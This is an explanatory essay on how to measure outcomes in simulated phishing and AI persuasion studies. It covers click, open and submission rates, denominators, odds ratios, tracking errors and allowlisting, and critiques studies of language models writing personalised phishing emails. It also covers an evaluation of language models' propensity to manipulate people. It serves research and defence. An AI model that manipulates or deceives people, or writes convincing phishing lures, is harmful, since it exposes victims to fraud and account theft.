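# Choosing outcome measures for AI manipulation studies, from opening a message to real harm

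## The steps from message to harm, and what counts as success

Phishing is fraud in which an attacker sends a message, usually an email, that seems to come from a person or organisation the recipient trusts. The aim is to get the recipient to hand over information or do something else that helps the attacker. The story the message tells, such as a missed delivery or an urgent request from a manager, is called the lure. Spear phishing is phishing written for one particular recipient. Baki and Verma (2021), in *Sixteen Years of Phishing User Studies*, date phishing to at least 1995. *Phishing Guidance* (2023), published jointly by the American security bodies CISA, NSA, FBI and MS-ISAC, separates two main purposes: getting login credentials, such as a username and password, and getting malicious software onto the recipient's device.

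Many organisations test or train their staff by sending them harmless imitations of these messages. Researchers also use this method, called simulated phishing, to compare lures, warnings and training courses. The *NIST Phish Scale User Guide* (Dawkins and Jacobs, 2023), written for the US standards agency, defines the two figures that organisations usually take from such an exercise. The click rate is the number of people who clicked the link or attachment, divided by the number on the message's mailing list. The reporting rate is the number who told the organisation about a suspicious email, divided by the same total. Many exercises also produce a submission rate, the share of recipients who enter credentials or other requested data.

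Experiments on AI persuasion grew out of a different worry, that a chatbot might change what people believe or do, perhaps by bypassing their ability to reason. In the Google DeepMind study *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), participants first rate their view of a topic from 0 to 100. Some then discuss the topic with a language model instructed to argue for one side, while a control group reads static cards that also lean towards one side. Everyone rates the topic again and then gets a chance to act on their view, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus payment.

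These studies do not all use the same outcome measure, which is the recorded event or score that researchers count as success or failure. Hable et al. (2024), in *Contextual Influences on Phishing Susceptibility*, note that phishing researchers define "susceptibility" by actions as different as clicking a link and giving away credentials. Some of the 82 user studies that Baki and Verma reviewed exposed people to realistic attacks, while others asked them to label examples as phishing or legitimate. So two papers can both report that 20% of people "fell for" a message but be describing quite different events.

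### Two sequences of steps

An attack aimed at passwords must complete six steps to cause harm. The mail system delivers the message instead of filtering it out. The recipient opens it, clicks the link, and enters a username and password on the linked page. Those details must then give the attacker usable access to an account. Finally, the attacker uses the account to steal money or do other damage, which is the downstream harm.

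The fifth step is easy to forget, but stealing a password often doesn't complete the crime. Many accounts also require a second proof of identity, such as a code or a physical key. CISA, NSA, FBI and MS-ISAC advise organisations to require one because it can make a stolen password much less useful, although attackers can still get past the weaker versions.

Simulated phishing stops before that point. The exercise in *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024), run inside a large organisation, logged messages sent, opened, clicked and replied to, as well as attachments, data entry and reports. It recorded that people had entered data but did not save their credentials. That is the responsible way to run a test, but it means the last two steps never happen, so any claim about them needs evidence from other sources.

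The steps of a persuasion study run roughly in parallel. The model makes an attempt, the person engages with it, the person's opinion moves, the person acts, and then that person or someone else comes to harm. Researchers use two words for different parts of this sequence. Propensity is how often an AI system uses manipulative tactics, whether or not they work, so it belongs to the first step. Efficacy is how much the system changes people's beliefs or actions compared with a control condition, so it belongs to the third and fourth. The fifth is out of reach in an experiment, since it would be unethical to harm participants on purpose, and Akbulut and colleagues use low-stakes choices as a proxy. (Such a stand-in is a surrogate measure.)

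Treating persuasion as a sequence is an old idea. The psychologist William McGuire listed twelve steps, from exposure to a message, through understanding it and yielding to it, to acting on it and making the new position part of oneself. According to The Communication Initiative's *Information-Processing Paradigm*, a person can reach a step in McGuire's model only after succeeding at all the earlier ones. *The VERB™ Campaign Logic Model* describes how the planners of one health campaign used the model to keep their expectations modest, estimating how large an effect they could hope for given that some of the audience drops out at every step.

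But the order is much less firm for persuasion than for phishing, where nobody can type a password into a page they never reached. In *How Advertising Works*, Vakratsas and Ambler reviewed more than 250 articles and books and found little support for any fixed order in time among the effects of advertising. Someone can sign a petition out of politeness and come to believe in it later. A conversation can also get someone to donate to a cause they already agreed with. In *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*, Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026) note that one conversation can shift one component of persuasion without changing the others, but that most studies record a single end-point. Because people do act without first changing their minds, a researcher who wants to know about actions has to measure actions.

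### Multiplying the steps

A conversion rate is the share of people at one step who go on to a stated later step. For the phishing sequence, the conversion rates multiply:

chance of loss per message sent = (delivered ÷ sent) × (opened ÷ delivered) × (clicked ÷ opened) × (data entered ÷ clicked) × (access usable ÷ data entered) × (loss ÷ access usable)

Each term is a count of the messages that reached that step. Every count except the first and last appears once as a numerator and once as a denominator, so they cancel, leaving losses divided by messages sent. The formula is therefore true by arithmetic, provided that every loss passes through every step and that each rate uses only the cases that survived the step before. The second condition causes trouble in practice. An analyst who multiplies a click rate from one study by a submission rate from another counts the clicking twice if that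 submission rate is calculated over all recipients. Even a correctly defined conversion rate may not apply to a different lure, since different lures draw clicks from different people.

The formula also gives only the chance that some loss occurs. The expected loss is that chance multiplied by the average size of a loss.

For persuasion, multiplying the chances of each step is not enough, because people can act even if their opinion doesn't move. The chance that a person acts is the chance that their opinion moves times the chance that they act if it does, plus the chance that it doesn't move times the chance that they act anyway. The second part is often large, since many people would have signed the petition without talking to a chatbot, so persuasion researchers need a control group. Phishing researchers can often do without one when they only want to know whether a message works at all,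 because almost nobody enters a password on an attacker's page unless something has led them there.

Reporting is a separate branch that can stop the sequence at several points, so it does not fit into the product of the conversion rates. A recipient can report a message without clicking, after clicking, or after entering a password and having second thoughts. If the security team acts quickly, it can remove the message from other inboxes, block the page or reset the password. One person's report can therefore lower the conversion rates for everyone else who got the same message. The value of a report depends on when it arrives and what the team does with it.

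### How a ranking can reverse

Here is an invented example. A security team sends two simulated phishing messages, A and B, to 1,000 people each.

| | Message A | Message B |
|---|---|---|
| People sent the message | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Clicked the link | 200 | 80 |
| Entered a password | 20 | 40 |
| Click rate | 20% | 8% |
| Clickers who entered a password | 10% | 50% |
| Submission rate | 2% | 4% |

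Message A is clearly more dangerous by click rate, but B is more dangerous by submission rate. This can happen for ordinary reasons. Perhaps A promised a funny video, and most of the people who clicked out of curiosity left when a login page appeared. B might have imitated a routine document-sharing notice, which interested fewer people, but those who clicked expected to log in.

Counting the accounts that the passwords would open can reverse the ranking by submission rate. Suppose that 16 of the 20 passwords from A would open an account, but only 8 of the 40 from B would, because most of the people who fell for B work in a department that requires a second proof of identity. A is then ahead again, by 16 accounts to 8.

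Real crime statistics show a similar reversal. According to Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026), the FBI received 191,561 complaints about phishing and spoofing (faking a sender's identity) in 2025, more than for any other category, and 72,984 about investment scams. Yet investment scams caused the largest losses, at $8.6 billion, while phishing was not among the ten costliest crimes listed by IC3, the FBI's complaint centre. Card and cheque fraud was tenth at $282 million, so phishing losses were below that. The average loss per complaint was therefore about $118,000 for investment scams and less than $1,500 for phishing. Part of this gap may be due to how complaints are classified, since a phishing email that leads to a fraudulent bank transfer can be counted as business email compromise, a separate category that cost about $3 billion.

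### Denominators, differences and odds

The denominator of a rate is the size of the group that the count is divided by. Of the 1,000 people who were sent message A, 200 clicked and 20 entered a password. The password rate is therefore 10% of those who clicked, or 2% of those who were sent the message. Both rates are correct, but readers can't use them to compare messages or studies unless they know the denominator.

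The choice of denominator can change the click rate a great deal. *Revisiting Email Spoofing Attacks* (2018) tested security warnings, and in one group only 94 of 243 participants were recorded as opening the email. The paper argues for dividing clicks by the number who opened it, because the rest never had a chance to see the warning. This makes the click rate about 2.6 times as high as dividing by all 243 participants. Counting only those who opened the email is sensible for judging a warning that appears only inside an open message, but it would be badly misleading for estimating how many accounts an organisation might lose per thousand messages sent.

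The difference between two rates can be stated in absolute or relative terms. If B's submission rate is 4% and A's is 2%, the absolute difference is 2 percentage points (4% minus 2%). The relative difference is 100%, since B's rate is twice A's. "Twice as effective" and "2 points more effective" describe the same result, but the first sounds much more alarming. The relative figure shows how the two messages compare, while the absolute figure shows how many more people are affected, here 20 in every 1,000.

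Many persuasion studies report an odds ratio instead. Odds are the number of people who did something divided by the number who did not. For B they are 40 to 960, or about 0.042, and for A they are 20 to 980, or about 0.020. The odds ratio is B's odds divided by A's, about 2.04. A value of 1 means no difference between the groups. When an outcome is rare, as here, the odds ratio is close to the ratio of the two rates, so 2.04 means roughly "twice as likely".

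When an outcome is common, an odds ratio above 1 overstates how many times as likely the outcome is in one group as in the other. Half of B's clickers entered a password, so their odds are 1. Of A's clickers, 20 entered a password and 180 didn't, so their odds are one ninth. The odds ratio is 9, but B's clickers were only five times as likely as A's to enter a password (50% against 10%).

An odds ratio also doesn't show how many more people changed their minds unless the reader knows the rate in the comparison group. Carrillo and colleagues cite a debate experiment in which GPT-4, given some basic facts about its opponent, raised the odds of opinion change by 81.7% relative to human persuaders (an odds ratio of 1.817). If 2% of people would change their minds with a human persuader, about 3.6% would with GPT-4, a gain of less than 2 percentage points. If 50% would with a human persuader,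 about 64.5% would with GPT-4, a gain of more than 14 points.

### Attacks that need no password

The six steps above describe one kind of attack, and others skip some of them. In September 2026, Microsoft and the British police disrupted EvilTokens, a subscription service for phishing. Microsoft's *Unmasking EvilTokens* (2026) describes AI-assisted lures and the theft of login tokens, which keep a person signed in. Loupia's *Microsoft et la police britannique démantèlent EvilToken* (2026) reports that customers of the service had broken into more than 12,000 Microsoft 365 mailboxes since February without stealing any passwords. A security team that tested its staff against this threat and counted only submitted passwords would have recorded a submission rate of zero, even if an attacker could have entered many mailboxes.

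Malicious software also changes the count, because the harmful act may be following the link or opening the attachment, with no login page involved. If a click alone were enough to start such an attack in messages A and B, A would be worse, affecting 200 people to B's 80.

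## How opens and clicks are recorded

Senders of ordinary email can't reliably tell whether someone has read their message, so phishing simulations use a method from marketing newsletters. Schneier on Security's *Apple Mail Now Blocks Email Trackers* (2022) describes the method. The sender puts an invisible image, typically a single white pixel, in the message but keeps the image file on a server. Each recipient's copy points to a different file name. When the recipient opens the message, the email program requests that file to display the image, and the server logs an open for that recipient.

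Links work in much the same way. When someone follows a link, the browser requests the page at that address and the server logs a click. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, put a 22-character random string in each link to count clicks without identifying anyone. GoPhish, a widely used simulation tool, gives each email address its own anonymous ID. According to *What You See is Not What You Get* (2023), GoPhish also stores the time of each request, the IP address it came from, and the user-agent string, a short text that identifies the program making the request.

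The server receives only a request, which may have come from the recipient's email program or browser, or from software that handled the message along the way.

The labels in a results table can also mislead. *A Study of Different Awareness Campaigns in a Company* (Gamisch and Pöhn, 2023) reports two GoPhish exercises at an IT firm with about 100 employees. In the first, 26% of participants clicked and 17% entered data, but the summary table gives 6% for "email opened" and 9% for "clicked link". The table seems to count each person only at the last step they reached, since 9% and 17% add up to 26%. If so, the 6% opened the email but went no further, and the true open rate was at least 32%, not 6%.

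### False and missing opens

Apple is the best-known source of false opens. Its *Mail Privacy Protection & Privacy* explains that the Mail app, by default, downloads remote images in the background whether or not the user engages with the email. The sender's server then logs an open for a message that may never have appeared on a screen. This affected emails to participants in *All of Us*, an American health research programme. *Engagement with health research summaries via digital communication* reports that the open rate became less reliable in September 2021, when Apple made the change, and that the researchers made the click rate their main measure from 2022. They thought the click rate had a major drawback too, because many participants probably read the short summaries without clicking for more.

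False opens also shrink the measured difference between two messages. Suppose 30% of people really open message A and 40% open message B, but half of each group use an email program that loads every image in advance. The server would log opens for 65% and 70%. The gap would fall from 10 percentage points to 5, and B's open rate would look 8% higher than A's instead of 33% higher.

Some Apple users may not produce false opens, which would make this harder to correct for. In *Apple's "Protect Mail Activity" Doesn't Work*, Mike Cardwell describes testing the feature on two iPhones and finding that images loaded only when he opened the message. Apple told him the feature was working as expected. This is one person's test with one kind of email account, but it is a reason not to simply subtract all Apple opens.

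Other settings prevent real opens from being recorded. Microsoft's *Attack simulation training deployment considerations and FAQ* notes that Outlook blocks automatic image downloads in messages from the internet by default, so someone can read the whole message without the server logging anything. For this reason, *Promoting Engagement With a Digital Health Intervention (HeLP-Diabetes)* warned that its email opens might be an underestimate. False and missing opens can't be expected to cancel out, because both depend on the email program. A department that reads its mail on iPhones and one that uses Outlook could have very different open rates even if they behave identically.

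I would like a measured error rate here, but the

 published studies tend to allow for the error instead of measuring it. In a field experiment on disaster preparedness emails, *Enhancing climate resilience with proximal cues in personalized climate disaster preparedness messaging*, 54.9% of one group and 53.2% of the other opened the message. Partly because of noise from automatic opens, the researchers decided to treat any effect within about 10% on the odds ratio scale as too small to matter. They still couldn't tell whether the difference was real or negligible.

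### False and missing clicks

Clicks are harder to trigger by accident than opens, but security software routinely triggers them. M3AAWG's *Exploring the Growing Impact of Nonhuman Interactions (NHI) on Email Send Metrics*, from an industry group that works against email abuse, explains that scanners follow the links in a message and analyse the pages they lead to. The sender's server logs each visit as a click, an open or both. Because each link is unique to one recipient, the false click goes on that person's record.

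A scanner can cause an employee who correctly reports a test message to be recorded as having clicked a link in it. Microsoft's simulation tool lets employees report suspicious messages, and some organisations send those reports to their own mailbox. Microsoft warns that if this mailbox isn't exempt from security checks, a scanner may open the links in the reported message, and the system then assigns training to the employee who reported it. Forwarding a test message can also produce a false click.

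These errors matter most when few people click. If the true click rate is 2%, scanners that visit the links in 2% of messages will nearly double the recorded rate.

Researchers can catch some false clicks by checking the details of each request. Gamisch and Pöhn show a log in which the click comes before the open, and they attribute this to a spam filter checking the link before the person saw the email. *What You See is Not What You Get* removed events whose IP addresses belonged to hosting companies or the email provider instead of the user's local network. That rule is sensible for clicks, but it could throw out real opens along with false ones because Apple sends all remote images through relays that hide the user's address.

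Some real clicks also go unrecorded. Google Chrome blocks some of Microsoft's simulated phishing pages with a warning, and a company firewall can block the outgoing request. In *Phishing in Organizations*, Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021) could detect when an employee enabled macros (small programs inside a document) in an attachment, but not when someone only opened the attachment and closed it. For emails with attachments, they set the number of clicks equal to the number of dangerous actions, which they acknowledge underestimates clicks.

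### Allowlisting

A good spam filter will stop many simulated phishing messages because they look like phishing. Organisations usually prevent this by allowlisting the test, which means telling the mail system to let messages from a particular sender through. In Microsoft's *Configure the advanced delivery policy for third-party phishing simulations*, an administrator registers the sending domain and IP address. The filters then take no action on the messages, and the link scanner neither blocks nor visits the links. Allowlisting therefore gets the mail delivered and prevents many false clicks.

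The result is a click rate for messages that got through the filter. To estimate how many clicks a real attacker would get per message sent, an analyst must multiply this rate by the share of the attacker's messages that would pass the filter. If the click rate is 10%, an attacker gets 100 clicks per thousand messages sent when all of them pass, but only five when 5% pass.

That share can range from almost none to nearly all. The university's filter flagged only 1 of 3,949 emails in the study by Czybik and colleagues, so allowlisting may have made little difference there. But when a hospital system set up its allowlisting incorrectly for two groups of employees, the filter quarantined nearly all of their test messages. The hospital system used templates from a commercial library, which filters may recognise more easily than a new message for each person.

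### How one study cleaned its data

The hospital case comes from *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025), an eight-month randomised trial of training at UC San Diego Health. The researchers used clicks as their main measure of failure and took several steps to make sure each click came from an employee who could have seen the message.

They first removed people who were not active, full-time employees in a given month, along with temporary users and accounts that belonged to a role instead of a person. They also dropped anyone who had not logged into Office 365 during the study. Unused accounts produce no clicks, so including them would have made the workforce look safer than it was. This left 19,789 employees.

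The researchers next excluded data from two groups whose mail was quarantined because of the allowlisting error, one group for the third month and the other for the fourth. Each made up about a quarter of the control condition, whose members received no training. If 10% of the control condition would normally have clicked, quarantining a quarter of the messages would have lowered the recorded rate to about 7.5%. That error of 2.5 points, though confined to one month, is larger than the average difference of 1.7 points that the study found between trained and untrained employees, and it would have made training look less effective.

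In two of the early months of Ho and colleagues' study, a wrong setting let Microsoft's scanner visit some of the links. The researchers removed every click that came from a Microsoft network. An employee's own click stayed in the data even if the scanner had visited the same link. If only the scanner had visited it, the employee no longer counted as having failed. The rule is reasonable for an organisation whose email runs entirely on Microsoft's service, though it would miss a scanner run by another company. Ho and colleagues don't give the number of clicks they removed, so other researchers can't take a false-click rate from the study.

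### Sent or delivered

Even when clicks are counted accurately, dividing them by emails sent rather than emails delivered can change a comparison. Czybik and colleagues compared personalised phishing emails with a generic one, all written by language models. The personalised emails drew 330 clicks from 3,310 sent, of which 3,177 were delivered. The generic email drew 65 clicks from 2,165 sent, of which 1,735 were delivered.

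| Denominator | Personalised | Generic | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sent | 10.0% | 3.0% | 7.0 points | 3.3 |
| Delivered | 10.4% | 3.7% | 6.6 points | 2.8 |
| Published rates | 10.0% | 3.7% | 6.2 points | 2.7 |

The paper states that its click rates are percentages of delivered emails, but the published 10.0% is 330 divided by the number sent. The published 3.7% does use the number delivered. Mixing the two denominators makes personalisation look slightly less effective than using either one for both conditions would.

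The rate per email delivered is better than the rate per email sent for comparing the messages. The researchers had collected addresses from the web and couldn't check in advance which were still active. About 20% of the generic emails failed to arrive, against 4% of the personalised ones, and most of the generic emails went to people the researchers had found no public information about. Dividing by emails sent therefore counts dead addresses against the generic message. An attacker working from the same list would still care about the rate per email sent, because emails to dead addresses reach no one.

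But changing the denominator doesn't make the two groups alike. Among people with public information online, 18 of the 264 who received the generic email clicked (6.8%). Using that rate as the baseline, the ratio falls to about 1.5.

### What an open can support

An open means the message probably appeared in front of someone. If few people click, open records can help researchers tell whether people saw the message and resisted it or never saw it. Lain and colleagues did not record opens, so they could not calculate what proportion of people who opened the message went on to click.

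An open rate and a click rate aren't always enough to calculate the share of openers who clicked. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) analysed 17 simulated phishing campaigns at an American university between 2016 and 2020. It reports a click rate of 12.47% across all the campaigns and an open rate of 35.15% across only those with open tracking switched on. Dividing the click rate by the open rate suggests that about 35% of people who opened a message clicked, but that figure is wrong if the campaigns with open tracking used more or less tempting lures than the rest.

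Missing opens also affect click rates calculated only among people who opened the email. In *Revisiting Email Spoofing Attacks*, 48.9% of the 94 people who opened an email without a security warning clicked, compared with 37.2% of the 86 who opened one with a warning. If another 20 people in each group had read the email with images blocked and not clicked, the rates would be about 40% and 30%. The warning would still appear to reduce clicks, but the email would look less dangerous with or without it.

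An open can't show that the message deceived anyone. People open emails to find out what they are, and an employee who opens a phishing message, recognises it and reports it produces the same open event as one who believes it.

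## What a click rate shows about deception

A click is better evidence of deception than an open, because the recipient has done something the sender wanted. But people also click for reasons other than believing the message. Czybik and colleagues invited everyone who clicked on one of their test emails to fill in a short survey, but very few did. Of the 330 people who clicked the link in a personalised AI-written email, 19 rated the statement "I suspected something was wrong", and their average was 3.6 on a scale where 5 meant strong agreement. The strongest motive they gave for clicking was curiosity. They answered after a web page had told them the email was a test, so some may have remembered more suspicion than they had felt. Even so, some of them probably had doubts and clicked anyway, and a click rate counts them the same as people who fully believed the message.

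Not clicking is ambiguous too. *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) compares how well humans and language models detect phishing, and it counts everyone who didn't click the link as having detected the email. Some of those people may never have opened it, or may have believed it but had no interest in the offer.

### What the recipients expected

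In a 2024 experiment, Heiding and colleagues recruited 101 volunteers at universities with flyers and emails. Each volunteer gave an affiliation and a field of work, and the researchers randomly assigned them to four groups. The control group got an adapted spam email about a research workshop. The second group got a "human expert" email, written by the researchers, inviting them to join a research project. For the third group, an AI tool searched the web for information about each person and wrote each of them a separate email. The fourth group got emails from the same tool, but the researchers could correct them before sending.

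The click rates were 12% for the control email, 54% for the human expert email, 54% for the AI emails and 56% for the AI emails with human help. The last two rates appear to come from the same number of clicks, 14 out of 26 and 14 out of 25.

The sign-up form told volunteers to expect "targeted marketing emails" and didn't mention phishing or link tracking, because that would have put them on their guard. This was a sensible precaution, but it makes the clicks hard to interpret. Someone who has agreed to receive targeted emails may click a link in one about their own research field because the email looks like what they signed up for. This would raise the click rates, probably more for the personalised emails than for the control email, which hardly looked targeted. Part of the 42-point gap between the AI and control emails could therefore come from the consent procedure.

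In their own explanations, about 40% of the volunteers who answered in the two AI groups said that the personal details made them trust the email, compared with about 20% in the expert group and nobody in the control group. The emails had clearly deceived some of these people, but we can't tell from their answers how many, because a person can trust an email more and still guess that it belongs to the study.

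Czybik and colleagues sent phishing emails to 7,741 employees of TU Braunschweig, a German university, who had not volunteered. A week before the first phishing email, all of them received a message announcing a phishing awareness exercise. It linked to training material and told them to delete suspicious emails without clicking, even if they thought an email was part of the exercise. The university's administration and staff council had insisted on this warning.

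| | Heiding and colleagues | Czybik and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients | 101 volunteers | 7,741 university staff |
| What they knew | Targeted marketing emails would come | A phishing exercise would come |
| Generic email | 12% | 3.7% (AI), 4.1% (human) |
| Personalised AI email | 54% | 10.0% |
| Human email for comparison | 54%, one text for the whole group | 24.2%, one text per person |

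Czybik and colleagues cite an earlier field experiment in which unwarned people clicked more, and they reasonably conclude that their own click rates are probably lower bounds. They also expect personalisation to make an even bigger difference among unwarned staff, but this doesn't follow. A warning might remind people of typical phishing emails, such as a request to reset a password, and so prevent more clicks on generic messages than on personal ones. The warning would then have increased the ratio of personal to generic clicks.

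The 54% and the 10% therefore measure different quantities. The models also differed. Heiding and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading commercial model at the time, while Czybik and colleagues ran small open models on their own hardware. All of these are now far behind the best models, so neither figure is strong evidence of what current AI could do.

### Did the AI match the human experts?

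The most quoted result from Heiding and colleagues, that AI and human experts tied at a 54% click rate, depends partly on a formatting error. In 11 of the 24 expert emails, the error made the last 25 words of the message part of the link, so the recipient saw a large block of clickable text. Eight of those 11 people clicked, or 73% (the paper gives 72%). The whole expert group produced 13 clicks, so only 5 of the 13 people who received the email as intended clicked, or 38%.

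Without the faulty emails, the AI is 15 percentage points ahead of the experts instead of level with them. This doesn't prove that the AI was better, because 13 people is a tiny sample. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from the AI being 17 points behind to 48 points ahead. Even with all 24 expert emails included, the interval runs from 28 points behind to 27 points ahead. The experiment found no difference between the AI and the experts, but it was too small to show that they were equal.

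The researchers say the effect of the error may be noise. They compare the 72% with the 54% for the whole group, which includes the same 11 people. The cleaner comparison is 8 of those 11 against 5 of the other 13. If the error made no difference, a gap at least this large, in either direction, would occur by chance about one time in eight (Fisher's exact test), so the error may well have had no effect. If it did raise the click rate, a likely reason is that a large link is easier to notice, or to tap by accident, which would not make the message any more believable.

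The experts wrote one email to suit anyone in a group of academics, while the AI wrote a separate email for each person. Czybik and colleagues made a more direct comparison. A senior researcher spent up to five minutes reading about each of 100 people and two minutes writing each email, using the same public information and invented senders as the AI. Of the 99 people whose email arrived, 24 clicked, more than twice the AI's rate. This result is much less likely to be chance, but the study compared only one person with weak models.

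### Finding the right comparison group

Czybik and colleagues report that personalisation by AI "almost triples" the click rate. But the researchers found public information for only 4,010 of the 7,741 staff, and the rest got a generic email. People without a public profile may use email differently from their colleagues, and some may rarely check it.

The researchers anticipated this problem and sent generic emails to 600 people who did have public profiles, half of them written by AI and half by a person. They also divided everyone with a profile into three groups, according to how much the AI had to say about them. The detailed results in their appendix allow a fairer comparison, with both kinds of generic email combined and all rates calculated per email delivered:

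| Public information | Personalised AI email | Generic email | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 12.7% (136 of 1,073) | 5.5% (10 of 183) | 7.2 points |
| Medium | 12.1% (128 of 1,062) | 6.6% (12 of 181) | 5.4 points |
| High | 6.3% (66 of 1,042) | 5.5% (10 of 183) | 0.9 points |
| All with a profile | 10.4% (330 of 3,177) | 5.9% (32 of 547) | 4.5 points |

Among people without a profile, only 3.6% clicked on a generic email. People with profiles were thus more likely to click even without personalisation, which multiplied their click rate by about 1.8 rather than almost 3. The 95% interval for this ratio is wide, from about 1.2 to 2.5, because the comparison includes only 32 clicks on generic emails. The ratio is 1.5, as given earlier, if the baseline is only the AI-written generic email, and 2.1 if it is only the human-written one.

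The bottom group in the table is odd, since more information should make an email more convincing. The researchers think the models handled long profiles badly, paraphrasing them into vaguer emails with fewer recognisable details. Alternatively, people with a large public presence may be harder to fool. The results for the generic emails give little support to that idea, because people with large profiles clicked on them about as often as everyone else, though ten clicks are too few to settle the question.

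Sources give different ratios for this study. The preprint gives 2.74, which matches the click rate for all personalised emails, including the 99 that a human wrote, divided by the rate for all generic ones (10.8% ÷ 3.9%). BIFOLD's *AI Goes Phishing* (2026), a page from the Berlin research institute where part of the team works, gives 2.4 without explanation but also calls the AI emails "three times as effective". Dividing 10.0% by the 4.1% for the human-written generic email would produce 2.4, but the preprint also uses that figure for the advantage of human-written personalised emails over AI-written ones. Czybik and colleagues' abstract on the conference website still says "almost triples". The choice of comparison group matters more than the choice between these figures.

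Even the ratio of 1.8 doesn't isolate the effect of personalisation, because the emails also differed in topic. One generic email asked people to deal with a password for a file-sharing service, and the other invited them to take a survey. The personalised emails mostly offered conferences, seminars and collaborations. The password email also closely resembled earlier tests at the same university, which staff may have remembered. To measure the effect of personal details alone, researchers would have to send the same conference invitation with and without them.

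### How much the lure matters

An email's topic can affect its click rate far more than whatever a study is trying to measure. In Ho and colleagues' trial of phishing training, the hospital system sent its staff ten different simulated phishing emails over eight months. The click rate was 1.8% for an email about resetting an Outlook password and 30.8% for one about a change to the vacation policy. An email about enrolling for employee benefits got only 7.6%, though one might expect it to work much like the vacation email.

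This range of 29 points is about 17 times the average difference of 1.7 points between trained and untrained staff. The control group clicked on 31.0% of the vacation emails and 1.6% of the Outlook emails. If an organisation sent the vacation email in January, trained everyone in March and sent the Outlook email in June, a simple before-and-after comparison would show a steep fall in clicks even if the training had no effect. If it sent the emails in the opposite order, the same training would appear harmful. Ho and colleagues suggest that this may be why some earlier studies without control groups found large benefits.

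The researchers accounted for the large differences between emails by sending each lure to both trained and untrained people, in several different orders. They then used a statistical model to compare people who had received the same lure, and estimated that training lowered the odds of clicking by 9.5%. They could not have found such a small effect among those differences without random assignment and a control group.

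The AI experiments had control groups but tested very few lures. Czybik and colleagues tested one generic email written by a human and one written by an AI, each on more than 2,000 people. That is enough to measure how well those two emails worked at that university, but it provides little evidence about generic phishing in general. Better evidence would require a wider variety of emails, not more recipients. The hospital's vacation email was also generic, and its click rate was three times that of the AI's personalised emails. The two workplaces are too different to compare directly, but a different generic lure at TU Braunschweig could plausibly have erased the AI's advantage.

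### One email or eight months of emails

Ho and colleagues also show that a click rate depends heavily on the period it covers. In the first month, 9.7% of employees clicked. After eight months, 56% had clicked at least once. The first figure covers one round of emails, while the second counts everyone who clicked in any round, so it cannot fall and can rise even if employees become no easier to deceive.

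A cumulative rate also shows whether the same people keep clicking. The average click rate per email in this study was about 12.7%, and the average employee received about 7.5 emails. If every employee had been equally likely to click each time, about 64% would have clicked at least once:

1 − (1 − 0.127)^7.5 ≈ 0.64

If the same gullible people had always been the ones clicking, the cumulative rate would have stayed near 31%, the rate for the most tempting email. The actual rate was 56%, much closer to the first case. About a quarter of employees (25.9%) clicked at least twice and 3.5% at least four times, so some people were more vulnerable than others, but most were vulnerable to at least one email.

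The university data that Hydari and colleagues analysed show a similar mixture. People who had clicked on one simulated phishing email clicked on the next one 20.0% of the time, compared with 9.3% for people who had not. Part of this gap exists because the clickers already differed from the others. Clicking might also change a person's later behaviour, especially since each click led to a training page. After adjusting for lasting differences between people and for their earlier behaviour, Hydari and colleagues estimate that a click raised the chance of clicking next time by between 1.4 and 7.1 percentage points. They conclude that most repeat clicking reflects lasting differences between employees. An organisation that picks out "repeat clickers" is therefore detecting a real difference, but one or two emails are a poor way to measure it. In the hospital trial, hundreds of people avoided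 the first seven emails and clicked on the eighth.

The click rate for a single email suits comparisons between two messages. The cumulative rate is better for estimating how many employees an attacker could eventually reach, as long as the report says how many emails people received and how tempting they were. Two equally careful workforces could have very different rates if one was measured after a single email (10%) and the other after eight (56%).

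### Rating the difficulty of a lure

A low click rate in a phishing exercise may only mean that the test email was too easy or resembled an earlier one. NIST, the US standards agency, warns that organisations that ignore this can get a false sense of security. Most organisations can't run a large trial every time they want to know whether their staff are improving. NIST had this problem with its own exercises, where click rates ranged from 3.2% to 49.3% according to its slides, so it developed the Phish Scale, which rates how hard it is for people to recognise a particular email as phishing. Greene, Jacobs and Dawkins (2020) say in *The New NIST Phish Scale, Revealing Why End Users Click* that the scale draws on more than four years of the agency's training data.

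A person who uses the scale judges two things. The first is how many cues the email contains, meaning visible signs that something is wrong, such as spelling mistakes, odd formatting or a suspicious link. The second is premise alignment, which is how well the story fits the recipients' work and the emails they normally get. A table then combines the two judgements into a difficulty rating:

| | Weak alignment | Medium alignment | Strong alignment |
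|---|---|---|---|
| Few cues | Medium | Hard | Hard |
| Some cues | Easy to medium | Medium | Hard |
| Many cues | Easy | Medium | Medium |

*Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work* (Rozema and Davis, 2025) tested the scale on 12,511 employees of an American financial technology company. Two members of the company's security staff independently rated each of 19 emails, bringing in a third person if they couldn't agree. Each employee received one randomly chosen email. The click rate was 7.0% for easy emails, 8.7% for medium ones and 15.0% for hard ones.

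The ratings put the three groups in the right order, yet difficulty explained only 0.7% of the variation in who clicked. Both results can hold because 85% of people don't click even on a hard email, so knowing that an email is hard barely helps predict whether a particular person will click. The low percentage makes the scale a poor way to predict individual behaviour, but a doubling of the click rate still matters.

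The bigger weakness for adjusting click rates is that the categories are broad. The average click rates in this test run from 7% to 15%, while those for the emails in the hospital trial ran from about 2% to 31%. Two emails with the same rating could have very different click rates, so an organisation whose click rate falls from 15% to 10% between two "hard" emails can't be sure that its staff have improved. The rating also depends on the workplace, since an email about a hospital's dress code might fit perfectly there but make no sense at a software company.

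Rozema and Davis also found no significant effect of training. Among untrained people, 9.8% clicked, compared with 10.5% of trained people. But the company could spare only 462 people for the untrained group, and the 95% interval for the difference runs from a click rate about 2 percentage points lower among trained people to one 3.5 points higher. That range includes the 1.7-point benefit that Ho and colleagues found, so the two results are compatible.

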